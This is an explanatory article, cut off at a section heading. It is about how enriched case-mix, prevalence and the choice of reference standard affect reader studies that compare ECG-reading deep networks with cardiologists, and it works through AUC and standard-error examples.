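# Enriched case-mix in reader studies comparing deep networks with specialist clinicians on ECG interpretation

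## Reader studies, the ECG and the area under the ROC curve

In a reader study, clinicians, called readers, interpret a fixed set of medical cases, and investigators score their answers against a reference standard, the test or expert panel used to determine whether each patient has the condition. Much of the method comes from radiology. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used reader studies to compare cardiologists with deep networks, a kind of machine-learning program, at interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

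Many of the conditions in these comparisons are rare. A few hundred ECGs from ordinary practice might include only a handful of patients with a given condition, too few to measure performance reliably. Investigators therefore often add more patients who have it, which is called enrichment. Enrichment makes the study feasible, but it can also change the network's score, the clinicians' score and the gap between them.

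### What an ECG records and what a network does with it

For a standard 12-lead ECG, a technician places ten electrodes on the patient's limbs and chest. The machine turns their signals into twelve voltage traces, called leads, each showing the heart from a different angle, usually for ten seconds. A normal heartbeat produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a T wave as the ventricles recover. According to Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026) in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, clinicians check the rate and rhythm, measure the intervals between waves, and look for waves or segments with an abnormal shape or height. They use these features to diagnose rhythm disturbances, conduction blocks and poor blood supply to the heart muscle.

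A deep network takes the raw voltages as input instead of measurements made from them. Ten seconds of twelve leads at 250 samples per second come to 30,000 numbers. A well-documented early example, now of historical interest, is the 34-layer network that Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues built for single-lead recordings from a wearable monitor and described in *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). Its layers slide short filters, each 16 samples long, along the trace and combine the results. About once a second, the network outputs a probability for each of 14 classes: twelve abnormal rhythms, normal rhythm and noise. The researchers had 64,121 recordings that technicians had labeled by hand. They trained the network by adjusting its internal weights until it gave high probabilities to the right labels, without programming in features such as the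 P wave or the QT interval.

Researchers can label each ECG with the result of a different test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart or a blood potassium level, instead of a person's reading of the tracing, and train the network to predict that result. Shaulian and colleagues trace this line of work to 2019, when one group trained a network to detect a weakly pumping heart. Later networks have been trained to detect thickened heart muscle, valve disease, abnormal potassium levels and many other conditions. For a single condition, the network usually gives each ECG a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning stronger suspicion.

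### How a reader study works

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested their network on 336 recordings. Committees of three cardiologists discussed each recording and agreed on a label, which became the reference standard. Six other cardiologists then labeled the same recordings on their own, and the network scored higher than their average.

It matters that the readers and the clinicians who settled the truth were different people. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance for radiology software, recommends this separation. In *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a large ECG dataset, twenty cardiologists who had each reviewed at least 100 of the test ECGs scored a mean of 0.966 out of 1, but their own readings had helped to produce the labels. The paper acknowledges that a head-to-head comparison with the network is not entirely fair.

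Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, gave six cardiologists 403 ECGs, 260 of them from patients with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The cardiologists saw only the ECGs and did not know how many patients had the disease. On average they were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the researchers' network, MyoECG.

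In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret the same cases. These studies tend to be small. In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) reviewed 51 of them, all in medical imaging, and found medians of six readers and 48 patients with the disease.

### Thresholds, sensitivity and specificity

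In an invented example, a network scores nine ECGs. Four come from patients with the condition (the positives) and score 0.92, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30. The other five come from patients without it (the negatives) and score 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05.

Turning scores into decisions requires choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the network flags the three ECGs that scored 0.92, 0.75 and 0.70. Four measures describe the result.

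- Sensitivity is the share of positives that the network flags. Here it is two out of four, or 0.50.
- Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged: four out of five, or 0.80.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged ECGs that are truly positive: two out of three, or 0.67.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged ECGs that are truly negative: four out of six, also 0.67.

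Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct test result given the patient's true state. A doctor holding a test result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the condition, which can be determined from the predictive values.

The sensitivity and specificity at one threshold make up an operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches a third positive but also flags a second negative, so the operating point moves to a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.60. At 0.25 the network catches all four positives, but specificity drops to 0.40. Plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. A cardiologist who rates suspicion on a scale also produces a curve, but one who only answers yes or no produces a single operating point, which is hard to compare with a network's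 whole curve.

### The AUC as a count of pairs

The usual one-number summary of the curve is the area under it, the AUC. It has a meaning that needs no geometry, as Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. Pick one positive and one negative at random. The AUC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

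AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Four positives and five negatives make 20 pairs, few enough to check by hand. In the table, each row is a positive and each column is a negative. A cell holds 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative scores higher.

| Positive's score | vs 0.70 | vs 0.45 | vs 0.30 | vs 0.20 | vs 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
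| 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The total is 16.5 out of 20, so the AUC is 0.825. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes a geometric method, which is to cut the region under the curve into vertical strips and add up their areas. For these nine ECGs, the areas are 0.10, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.40, which also add up to 0.825. A network that ranked patients at random would score 0.5, and one that ranked every positive above every negative would score 1.

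The same count works for a human reader. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT images from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images formed 2,958 pairs, and the AUC was 0.893. The calculation uses only the order of the ratings, so it requires no assumption about their distribution.

The AUC's main limitation is that it measures ranking but not whether anyone has chosen a sensible threshold. The network in *CODE-II* ranked ECGs well, but its overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was only 0.706 on the test set. The researchers had chosen its thresholds on another set of ECGs with different prevalence and applied them unchanged.

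### Prevalence and case-mix

Enrichment can change either the prevalence or the case-mix of a set of cases, two properties that are easily confused. Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition. Case-mix is how severe the disease is in the positives and what the negatives have instead, which may be nothing or may be another heart disease that distorts the ECG in a similar way. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model*, a study of emergency patients with chest pain, drew roughly equal numbers of ECGs from each diagnostic category for two physicians to read, which changed how common each diagnosis was. The FDA guidance also describes a "stress test", a reader study in which investigators change the case-mix by adding cases with more challenging findings than clinicians normally see.

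The nine invented ECGs show why the distinction matters. Replace each negative with 100 identical copies, so that there are 4 positives and 500 negatives. Prevalence falls from 44% to 0.8%. Sensitivity at the 0.65 threshold is still 0.50 and specificity still 0.80, because each of these looks only within one group. The AUC is still 0.825, since every pair in the table now simply occurs 100 times. But the network flags 100 negatives along with its two positives, and the positive predictive value drops from 67% to 2%. The general formula, with *p* for prevalence, is:

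positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the negatives scoring 0.70 and 0.45 in the nine-ECG example were patients with some other heart disease, and we replace them with two healthy people who score 0.10 and 0.05. The case-mix changes, but prevalence stays at 44%. The positives now score higher than the negatives in 19 of the 20 pairs and tie in one, so the AUC rises from 0.825 to 0.975 even though the network is the same.

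A very similar pattern appears in real data. Ding and colleagues tested MyoECG on seven groups of patients. In five of them, the AUC stayed between 0.800 and 0.836, although the prevalence of cardiomyopathy ranged from 0.2% to 48.5%. In the other two, both from hospitals where the researchers had compared patients with relatively healthy controls, the AUC was 0.958 and 0.974. The most telling comparison is between two hospital sets with similar prevalence. In one, 48.5% of patients had cardiomyopathy, about half of the patients without it had narrowed coronary arteries or related disease, and the AUC was 0.811. In the other, prevalence was 53.6%, the controls were relatively healthy, and the AUC was 0.974.

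The hospitals surely differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment. Healthy negatives also cannot fully explain the differences in AUC. The group with 0.2% prevalence came from UK Biobank, a research cohort of volunteers, most of whom had no recorded heart disease, yet its AUC was only 0.808. Perhaps the volunteers with cardiomyopathy had mild cases, and because there were just 79 of them, the estimate is also imprecise. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic, since the AUC changed little across large changes in prevalence and the two high values came from sets with an unusual case-mix.

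Predictive values varied with prevalence, as the formula implies. At MyoECG's preset threshold, only 1.64% of the people it flagged in UK Biobank had cardiomyopathy, compared with 11% in a US hospital database where the prevalence was 2.4%. An unadjusted predictive value from an enriched set therefore means little outside that set. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* gives this warning about its own results, which came from testing readers on 129 malignant and 129 benign cases.

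Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, has the same weakness. The six cardiologists in the MyoECG reader study had an average sensitivity of 0.569 and specificity of 0.787. Because 64.5% of their cases were positive, sensitivity, the lower of the two, got most of the weight, and accuracy was 0.646. At a prevalence of 2.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 0.78.

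### What a gap on an enriched set could mean

Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.93 on an enriched set of ECGs and a group of cardiologists has 0.75. What can we infer from this gap about how they would compare on ordinary patients?

Taken literally, the result describes pairs of ECGs from the study set. Out of 100 random pairs of one positive and one negative, the network would rank about 93 correctly and the cardiologists about 75. A fixed network gives an ECG the same score whatever other ECGs are in the set. So if the investigators changed the case-mix only by adding positives, and drew both positives and negatives at random from those seen in ordinary practice, the network's 0.93 should carry over to ordinary patients, within chance variation.

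The FDA guidance warns of "context bias", in which readers realize that positives are unusually common and change how they read. If that happens, prevalence can shift the cardiologists' AUC of 0.75, even though prevalence isn't used to calculate the AUC.

Case-mix can change both the network's score and the cardiologists' score, and there is no reason to expect it to change them equally. If the added positives are patients with textbook changes that any cardiologist would recognize, the cardiologists will score higher than they would in the clinic and the gap may shrink. If they are patients whose ECGs look normal to the eye but contain a pattern that the network can detect, the gap will widen. A reported difference of 0.18 is compatible with either kind of enrichment, and the two can be distinguished only by the details of how the investigators chose their cases.

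## Testing clinicians on ECG tasks they find hard

Doctors diagnose some conditions from the ECG itself, such as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers. When specialists disagree about one of these recordings, investigators usually settle the matter by asking more specialists. Other diagnoses, measurements and outcomes are established without the ECG. Cardiac MRI shows disease of the heart muscle, a blood test gives the potassium level, and hospital records show whether a patient died within a year. Researchers can train a network to predict any of these from an ECG, but a cardiologist may never have learned to. The meaning of a performance gap between network and cardiologists therefore depends on the source of the reference standard.

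### When experts define the truth

In the best-known example, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (2019), Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a network much like their 2017 one on 91,232 single-lead recordings and tested it on 328 more, each from a different patient. For each test recording, a committee of three cardiologists again set the reference standard, and six others read it individually. All nine cardiologists, eight of them heart-rhythm specialists, helped set the standard for one third of the recordings and read the rest.

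The researchers compared the two sides by F1 score, which is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) are both high:

F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) / (PPV + sensitivity)

The network's average F1 was 0.837 and the average cardiologist's was 0.780. When the researchers set the network's thresholds to match the cardiologists' average specificity, its sensitivity was higher than theirs for all 12 classes. For atrial fibrillation and flutter, it was 0.861, against 0.710 for the cardiologists.

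The 0.780 measures how closely one cardiologist working alone agreed with three colleagues who had discussed the recording. Individual cardiologists agreed with each other only 72.8% of the time, so some disagreement with any committee was inevitable.

Scoring a reader against a committee's answers can make the score too low or too high. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, the committee is right on 95% of recordings and the reader is right on 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so the reader scores 86%, four points too low. But if the reader misreads every recording that the committee misreads, because the same recordings confuse both, the reader scores 95%, five points too high.

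The same arithmetic applies to a network, so the comparison favors whichever side labels ECGs more like the committee does. Hannun's network was trained on technicians' labels, and the researchers thought this might have lowered its score. A network also gets no credit for being right when the committee is wrong, so this kind of study can't show that a network reads ECGs better than a panel of experts.

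F1 scores can depend heavily on how a few recordings are labeled. When Hannun and colleagues scored whole recordings, ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, was the only class in which the network had a lower F1 than the cardiologists (0.681 against 0.769). The researchers reviewed the 16 recordings that the network had wrongly labeled ventricular tachycardia. The committee had labeled ten of them idioventricular rhythm, which differs only in being slower than 100 beats per minute, but in seven of those ten the heart rate had reached 100 at times. Relabeling the seven as ventricular tachycardia raised the network's F1 to 0.82, compared with the 0.77 reported for the cardiologists. However, the cardiologists also scored 0.77 under the original labels, so the researchers may have rescored only the network.

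### When another test defines the truth

The MyoECG study is a fuller example of the other kind of task, because Ding and colleagues scored six cardiologists' readings of 403 ECGs against the patients' clinical diagnoses. Two were residents with three years of experience, two were attending cardiologists with six, and two were senior cardiologists with 10 and 11. In the first of two rounds, they saw only the ECGs. After a one-month washout to give them time to forget the tracings, they read the same ECGs in a new random order, this time with the network's estimated probability of cardiomyopathy and its yes-or-no classification. They received no feedback on their performance between rounds.

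With the network's help, the cardiologists' average sensitivity rose by 0.109 (95% confidence interval 0.041 to 0.175), from 0.569 to 0.678. Specificity rose by 0.056 (0.004 to 0.108), from 0.787 to 0.843. The evidence for the specificity gain is weaker, because its interval included zero (−0.003 to 0.115) when the researchers also allowed for chance variation between cases.

The six cardiologists made 2,418 decisions in each round. In the second round, they corrected 317 earlier mistakes but got 100 wrong that they had previously got right. The net gain of 217 is nine percentage points, which would bring their accuracy to about 74%, below the network's 82.9%. They would have done better by copying the network's answers, but they often rejected correct ones.

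The cardiologists always had help in the second round, and no group reread the ECGs without it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reading the same tracings twice, although the washout and the lack of feedback make a large practice effect unlikely. Some of the 100 new mistakes probably reflect ordinary inconsistency between readings. The paper lists six of its authors as participants in the reader study, so the readers were probably not outsiders to the project.

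The choice of patients may have helped the network too. The network was right only 69.7% of the time on an ordinary test set of 823 patients from the same hospital. The controls in the reader study were relatively healthy, while more than half of the hospital's other patients without cardiomyopathy had heart failure or narrowed coronary arteries. Prevalence also differed, which affects accuracy by itself. The cardiologists never read the ordinary set, so nobody knows whether their scores would have fallen as far.

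Predicting death is an even more unusual use of an ECG. Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data*, trained a network on about 1.2 million ECGs to predict whether a patient would die within a year. On 168,914 other patients, its AUC was 0.88. Among the 45,285 whose ECGs a physician had interpreted as normal, it was still 0.85. The physicians were looking for recognized abnormalities, not trying to predict death, so calling these ECGs normal wasn't a mistake. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a 2026 review, lists two networks from other groups with AUCs of 0.812 and 0.894 for death within a year.

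In *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, Rjoob, Bond and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians can tell when the chest electrodes V1 and V2 are too high. They made the examples themselves, so they knew the correct answers. Using recordings from 117 electrodes across each patient's torso, they took the V1 and V2 signals from the proper position for correct examples and from two rib spaces higher for incorrect ones. They emailed a survey with 15 examples of each to 20 people from two conferences on computerized ECG analysis and cardiology.

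Eleven physicians replied. They had read an average of 437 ECGs in the past year. Their mean accuracy was 60% (sensitivity 54.5%, specificity 65.4%), while the best network's was 93%. The network must have been scored on a larger set than the 30 ECGs the physicians read, because its confidence interval is 91.5% to 94.5%, and with 30 ECGs the margin would be about nine points either way.

### What each side knows

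In the clinic, a cardiologist reading an ECG usually knows the patient's age and symptoms and may have an older tracing for comparison. Withholding this information makes sense if investigators want to know how much networks and cardiologists can each extract from the tracing, but it doesn't test how well cardiologists diagnose cardiomyopathy. Ding and colleagues explain that doctors make that diagnosis by combining the patient's symptoms with ultrasound, MRI and sometimes genetic tests. In the rhythm study, Hannun and colleagues suggest that some recordings were impossible to label with confidence because they were short, used a single lead and came without context.

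Giving the network or the clinicians extra information can distort the comparison, even when the information seems minor. Suppose a network receives each patient's age and the cardiologists don't. If patients with the condition are 70 years old on average, those without it are 60, and ages in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 years, the network could reach an AUC of 0.72 by ranking patients by age alone, without using the ECG. Sex can have the same effect if the condition is more common in one sex. The simplest remedy is to give both sides the same information. Another is to report how well age and sex alone predict the condition, so that a reader of the paper can see what the ECG adds.

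In *Translating Electrocardiograms to Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Useful for Cardiac Assessment*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) asked six physicians to look for cardiomyopathy in 111 patients, first from the ECG alone and then, a month later, with MRI images as well. Some of the images were real and others were generated from the ECG by the researchers' system, CardioNets. Using only the ECG, CardioNets had an AUC of 0.897, and its accuracy was 13.9% higher than the physicians' average when they had both the ECG and real MRI images.

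This result is surprising because MRI gives the most complete noninvasive picture of the heart muscle. One possible explanation is that the physicians didn't trust the images. When the researchers tested whether the physicians could tell real images from generated ones, the most senior physicians were the most likely to mistake real images for fakes. It would be risky to conclude from this study that an ECG read by a network is better than an MRI scan read by a doctor.

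### Practice with feedback

Training on labeled examples gives a network more practice with feedback than any reader gets. Ding and colleagues trained MyoECG to recognize cardiomyopathy, and chose its threshold, using patients from the hospital that later supplied the ECGs for the reader study. The cardiologists received no feedback on their answers. They also did not know the prevalence, which made it harder to decide how suspicious an ECG had to look before they called it positive.

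The mortality study offers some evidence that practice might not have closed the gap. Raghunath and colleagues surveyed three cardiologists on normal-looking ECGs and found that many of the features the network relied on were not apparent to them. The cardiologists generally couldn't see the patterns even after looking at 240 pairs of ECGs, each with one patient who had died and one who had survived, with the outcomes marked. But the survey had only three participants, and 240 pairs are a tiny fraction of what the network had trained on. A better experiment would give a larger group of readers several hundred practice cases, tell them the answer after each one, and measure whether they improve.

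Rjoob and colleagues gave their physicians a different kind of help by telling them exactly which error to look for. The researchers expected physicians to do worse in practice, where few would be thinking about electrode positions. However, the survey showed only leads V1 and V2, and a physician would normally have ten others to compare them with.

General-purpose language models that accept images are a useful contrast because they were trained on a great deal of text about ECGs but may have had little training in measuring one. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026), five such models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, interpreted 13 ECGs five times each. They gave the right category for features such as rhythm and QRS duration only 52.3% to 64.9% of the time, and their heart rate estimates were off by an average of 15 to 47 beats per minute. ECG interpretation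 was the weakest task in *CardioBench* (2026), a set of cardiology tests for language models, where the best ECG score was 20.15, compared with 51.68 for other heart images. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of the publicly available general models but still fell short of expert standards.

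Specific training makes a large difference to ECG interpretation. In *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on ECGs drawn on standard grid paper, with the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves marked in color, and on written reports based on measurements. The resulting model, LuminaECG, found 50.8% of urgent abnormalities in a German dataset it had not trained on. Without extra training, Claude Opus 4.7 found 9.6% and GPT-5.4 found 7.6%. These scores apply only to the versions tested, and newer general models have since come out. The comparison suggests that a low score from an untrained reader, human or machine, can reflect a lack of practice as much as a lack of ability.

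### Who counts as a specialist

A network may beat one group of clinicians and lose to another on the same ECGs. Such comparisons often use CODE-test, a set of 827 ECGs covering six abnormalities that doctors diagnose from the tracing, such as atrial fibrillation and blocked conduction. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (2020) reported that a network outperformed cardiology residents on these six. Gao and colleagues later used the same set to compare LuminaECG with several groups of readers by their average F1 score across the six abnormalities.

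| Reader | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 0.817 |
| Emergency medicine residents | 0.829 |
| LuminaECG | 0.840 |
| Cardiology residents | 0.862 |

LuminaECG also scored below the fully trained cardiologists and the 2020 network, but above the emergency residents, so whether it outperforms doctors depends on which doctors it is compared with. The differences are small, though, and the order of the groups changes from one abnormality to another. For right bundle branch block, a conduction problem on the right side of the heart, the medical students scored 0.928 and the emergency residents 0.852.

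Job titles are a poor guide to skill at a particular task. Hannun's readers were mostly rhythm specialists reading rhythms, which is about as strong a human comparison as possible. The six "cardiologists" in the MyoECG study included two residents, whose answers counted as much toward the average as those of the senior cardiologists. Rjoob's physicians varied widely in experience. The number of ECGs they had read in the past year had a standard deviation of 398, almost as large as the mean.

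The right comparison group also depends on who would read the ECGs in practice. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared a dedicated network and two language models with emergency physicians at recognizing blocked coronary arteries. Emergency physicians are a sensible choice because they often have to act on these ECGs before a cardiologist sees them. The right comparison group for cardiomyopathy is less clear, since no group of doctors routinely diagnoses it from the ECG alone.

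### What near-chance performance shows

The cardiologists in the MyoECG study clearly did better than guessing, although their accuracy was only 64.6%. Because 64.5% of the patients had cardiomyopathy, a reader who called every ECG positive would have been right 64.5% of the time. But the cardiologists flagged 57% of the patients with cardiomyopathy and only 21% of those without it, whereas someone guessing would flag about the same share of both groups. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is easier to compare with chance because guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence. The cardiologists' balanced accuracy was 0.68.

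The physicians looking for misplaced electrodes were closer to guessing. They scored 60%, where chance was 50% because half of their ECGs had been recorded with the electrodes placed correctly. The paper gives a confidence interval of 56% to 64%, but individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. If each of the 11 physicians counts as one observation, the interval is roughly 50% to 70%, which hardly rules out the possibility that a typical physician does no better than chance.

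Ding and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the four more experienced cardiologists sorted 100 ECGs from patients with cardiomyopathy into three types of the disease. Their average sensitivity across the types was 0.483, compared with 0.333 for guessing. It rose to 0.576 with the network's help, but the interval for the change included zero (−0.043 to 0.230). The researchers note that doctors don't routinely use an ECG alone to distinguish these types.

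Scores like these show that a particular group of readers, with the information and training they had, could see little of the condition in the tracings. The tracings may still contain signs of it, and a network that does well on the same ECGs is evidence that they do. But the network may be detecting something other than the disease, such as a difference between recording machines, which Gao and colleagues list among the shortcuts a model can learn. This risk is greater when the patients and controls come from different places.

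A near-chance score also doesn't mean that these doctors miss the disease in their own patients, for whom they can order a scan or a blood test. If nobody can read the condition from an ECG, outperforming cardiologists at it is a low standard, and calling the network "superhuman" gives us little idea of how good it is. The cardiologists' inability to read the condition can still be a strong argument for using the network. Many people have an ECG for some other reason and never have a heart scan, and a network that finds cardiomyopathy among them gives their doctors information they would otherwise not have. To judge whether this is worthwhile, we need to know how many patients the network would find and how many healthy people it would send for unnecessary scans, and we can't work out either from its lead over the cardiologists.

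The size of the network's lead also depends more on case-mix when clinicians perform poorly. Clinicians who are guessing will have an AUC of about 0.5 on any set of ECGs where they cannot see the condition, so any change in the network's AUC changes the gap by the same amount.

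## How the cases are chosen and why positives are added

Investigators planning a reader study of a rare condition first have to find enough patients who have it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep-Learning Algorithm (ECG12Net) for Detecting Hypokalemia and Hyperkalemia by Electrocardiography*, set aside 13,222 ECGs from emergency patients in Taiwan to test a network that estimates blood potassium. Only 2.8% of these ECGs came from patients with high potassium. At that rate, investigators would expect 60 positives in about 2,140 consecutive ECGs (60 / 0.028), but they would fall short about half the time. To be 95% sure of 60, they would need about 2,600.

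Clinicians also have to read every ECG in the set. In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model*, the 2026 chest-pain study, two physicians took an average of 23 to 24 seconds per ECG. At that speed, 2,140 ECGs would take each reader about 14 hours, almost all of it spent on patients without the condition. A set of 300 would take about two hours.

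### The margin of error

Simply reading fewer consecutive ECGs doesn't solve the problem, because the AUC then rests on very few positives. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, which measures how much the AUC would vary if investigators repeated the study with new patients. For a true AUC of *A*, with *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives, it is:

SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀) }

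Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. The formula needs them because the pairs behind an AUC overlap: one unusual patient affects every pair that includes him or her. Both quantities depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution makes little difference to the standard error. They suggest a slightly cautious approximation:

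Q₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

For a true AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and *A*² is 0.7225. With 150 positives and 150 negatives, the sum in square brackets is 0.1275 + 149 × 0.0166 + 149 × 0.0586, or 11.33. Dividing by 22,500 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.022. If the 300 ECGs are instead consecutive and only nine are positive, the sum is 0.1275 + 8 × 0.0166 + 290 × 0.0586, or 17.25. Dividing by only 2,619 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.081.

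| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 291 | 0.081 | ±0.16 |
| 30 | 270 | 0.045 | ±0.09 |
| 60 | 240 | 0.032 | ±0.06 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.022 | ±0.04 |

With nine positives, the 95% interval for the AUC would run from 0.69 to 1.01. The usual symmetric interval no longer works properly here, because an AUC can't exceed 1, but the range is still so wide that the results would hardly distinguish a mediocre network from an excellent one.

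Adding negatives would barely reduce the standard error. With nine positives, it would still be about 0.081 even if the negatives were unlimited, because every new negative is compared with the same nine people. To match the precision of the 150–150 set at a prevalence of 2.8%, investigators would need about 4,200 consecutive ECGs, 14 times as many as that set contains.

Comparing two AUCs takes even more cases. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a difference between 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability requires 176 positives and 176 negatives for each curve when the two curves come from different patients. Fewer cases are needed when a network and a cardiologist score the same patients, as in a reader study. None of these figures accounts for variation among readers, which adds further uncertainty.

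Investigators in other areas of medicine enrich for the same reasons. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, asked 17 radiologists to read mammograms from 250 women with cancer and 250 without. They say they chose the equal split to maximize statistical power while keeping the study feasible. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* states that enriched studies are meant to isolate the effect of the software and gain power, rather than to measure how well clinicians perform in the real world. Enrichment is reasonable for testing whether software helps its users, but less suitable when the main result is that a network beat cardiologists, since that is a claim about how well cardiologists perform.

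### Consecutive cases

In the simplest design, investigators set eligibility rules and take every eligible patient in order of arrival, without looking at the diagnosis. Each patient's sampling probability is therefore 1, and the prevalence in the study estimates the prevalence in practice. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (2026) used this design for chest X-rays, taking the first 1,000 consecutive images from each of three parts of a Glasgow health service. For a second set, the researchers drew 1,000 X-rays at random from a year's patients. Random sampling also preserves prevalence, within chance variation, if every patient has the same probability of selection.

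Even a consecutive series excludes some patients. Lin and colleagues could use an ECG only if the patient also had a potassium measurement within an hour of it, so their test set depended on whose potassium doctors had decided to measure. A paper should therefore report its eligibility rules and the number of patients excluded under each.

### All the positives and a random sample of negatives

A more efficient design keeps every positive and discards most of the negatives. Investigators define a group of patients, apply the reference standard to all of them, and randomly select which negatives to keep. They also record the total number of negatives in the group. Epidemiologists call this a nested case-control study.

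Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested how much the results change when a study includes only a sample of the negatives. They had complete data on 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, of whom 289 had one and 1,006 did not. From these patients they drew 100 smaller studies for each of four ratios of positives to negatives. When the ratio was one to one, each study contained all 289 positives and 289 of the 1,006 negatives, a sampling fraction of 0.287. Each sampled negative therefore represented 1 / 0.287, or 3.48, of the patients without a clot.

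The weight of 3.48 is needed to calculate predictive values, but not sensitivity, specificity or the AUC. For example, the D-dimer blood test was abnormal in 271 of the positives and about 178 of the sampled negatives. Without the weight, its positive predictive value is 271 / (271 + 178), or 60%. Counting each negative 3.48 times gives 271 / (271 + 3.48 × 178), or 30%, the same as in the full group.

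If the number of negatives available to sample is unknown, the weight can't be calculated, and neither can the predictive value. Biesheuvel and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of studies that collect positives and negatives from routine records without first defining the group they came from.

Chang, Lin and colleagues (2021) provide an extreme example of this design in *Detecting Digoxin Toxicity by Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Electrocardiography*. They trained a network to recognize patients with too much digoxin, a heart drug, in their blood. In more than seven years of hospital records, they found 61 suitable ECGs from 34 such patients. They used 48 of these for training, which left 13 positives and 16,198 negatives for validation. At 23 seconds per ECG, a physician would need over 100 hours to read the whole validation set.

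The researchers held what they called a human-machine competition, using all 13 positives and 52 randomly chosen negatives. This raised the prevalence from 0.08% to 20%. Four emergency physicians and five cardiologists read the 65 ECGs. The network's AUC was 0.929 on this set and 0.912 on the full validation set. Only one clinician, an emergency physician with five years of experience, clearly did better than the network.

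The two AUCs are close, as expected when negatives are sampled at random. Discarding 16,146 negatives also barely reduced precision. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.912 with 13 positives has a standard error of 0.056 with 52 negatives and 0.054 with all 16,198. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Chang and colleagues treated several ECGs from one patient as if they came from different people.

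The small number of positives limits what the competition can show about the clinicians. Their sensitivities ranged from 61.5% to about 92%, but this is a difference of only four ECGs, since they recognized between 8 and 12 of the 13 positives. The network recognized 11, one fewer than the most sensitive clinician. *A Deep Learning Algorithm for Detecting Acute Pericarditis by Electrocardiogram* (2022) describes a similar competition that was only slightly larger, in which seven doctors read 17 ECGs from patients with an inflamed heart lining and 70 from patients without it.

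Fifty-two negatives are also too few to estimate a predictive value, even with the correct weights. Each one represents about 311 ECGs, so the weighted positive predictive value would have been 3.4% if the network had flagged one of them and 1.7% if it had flagged two. On the full validation set, the positive predictive value was 1.98%.

### Equal numbers from each grade or diagnosis

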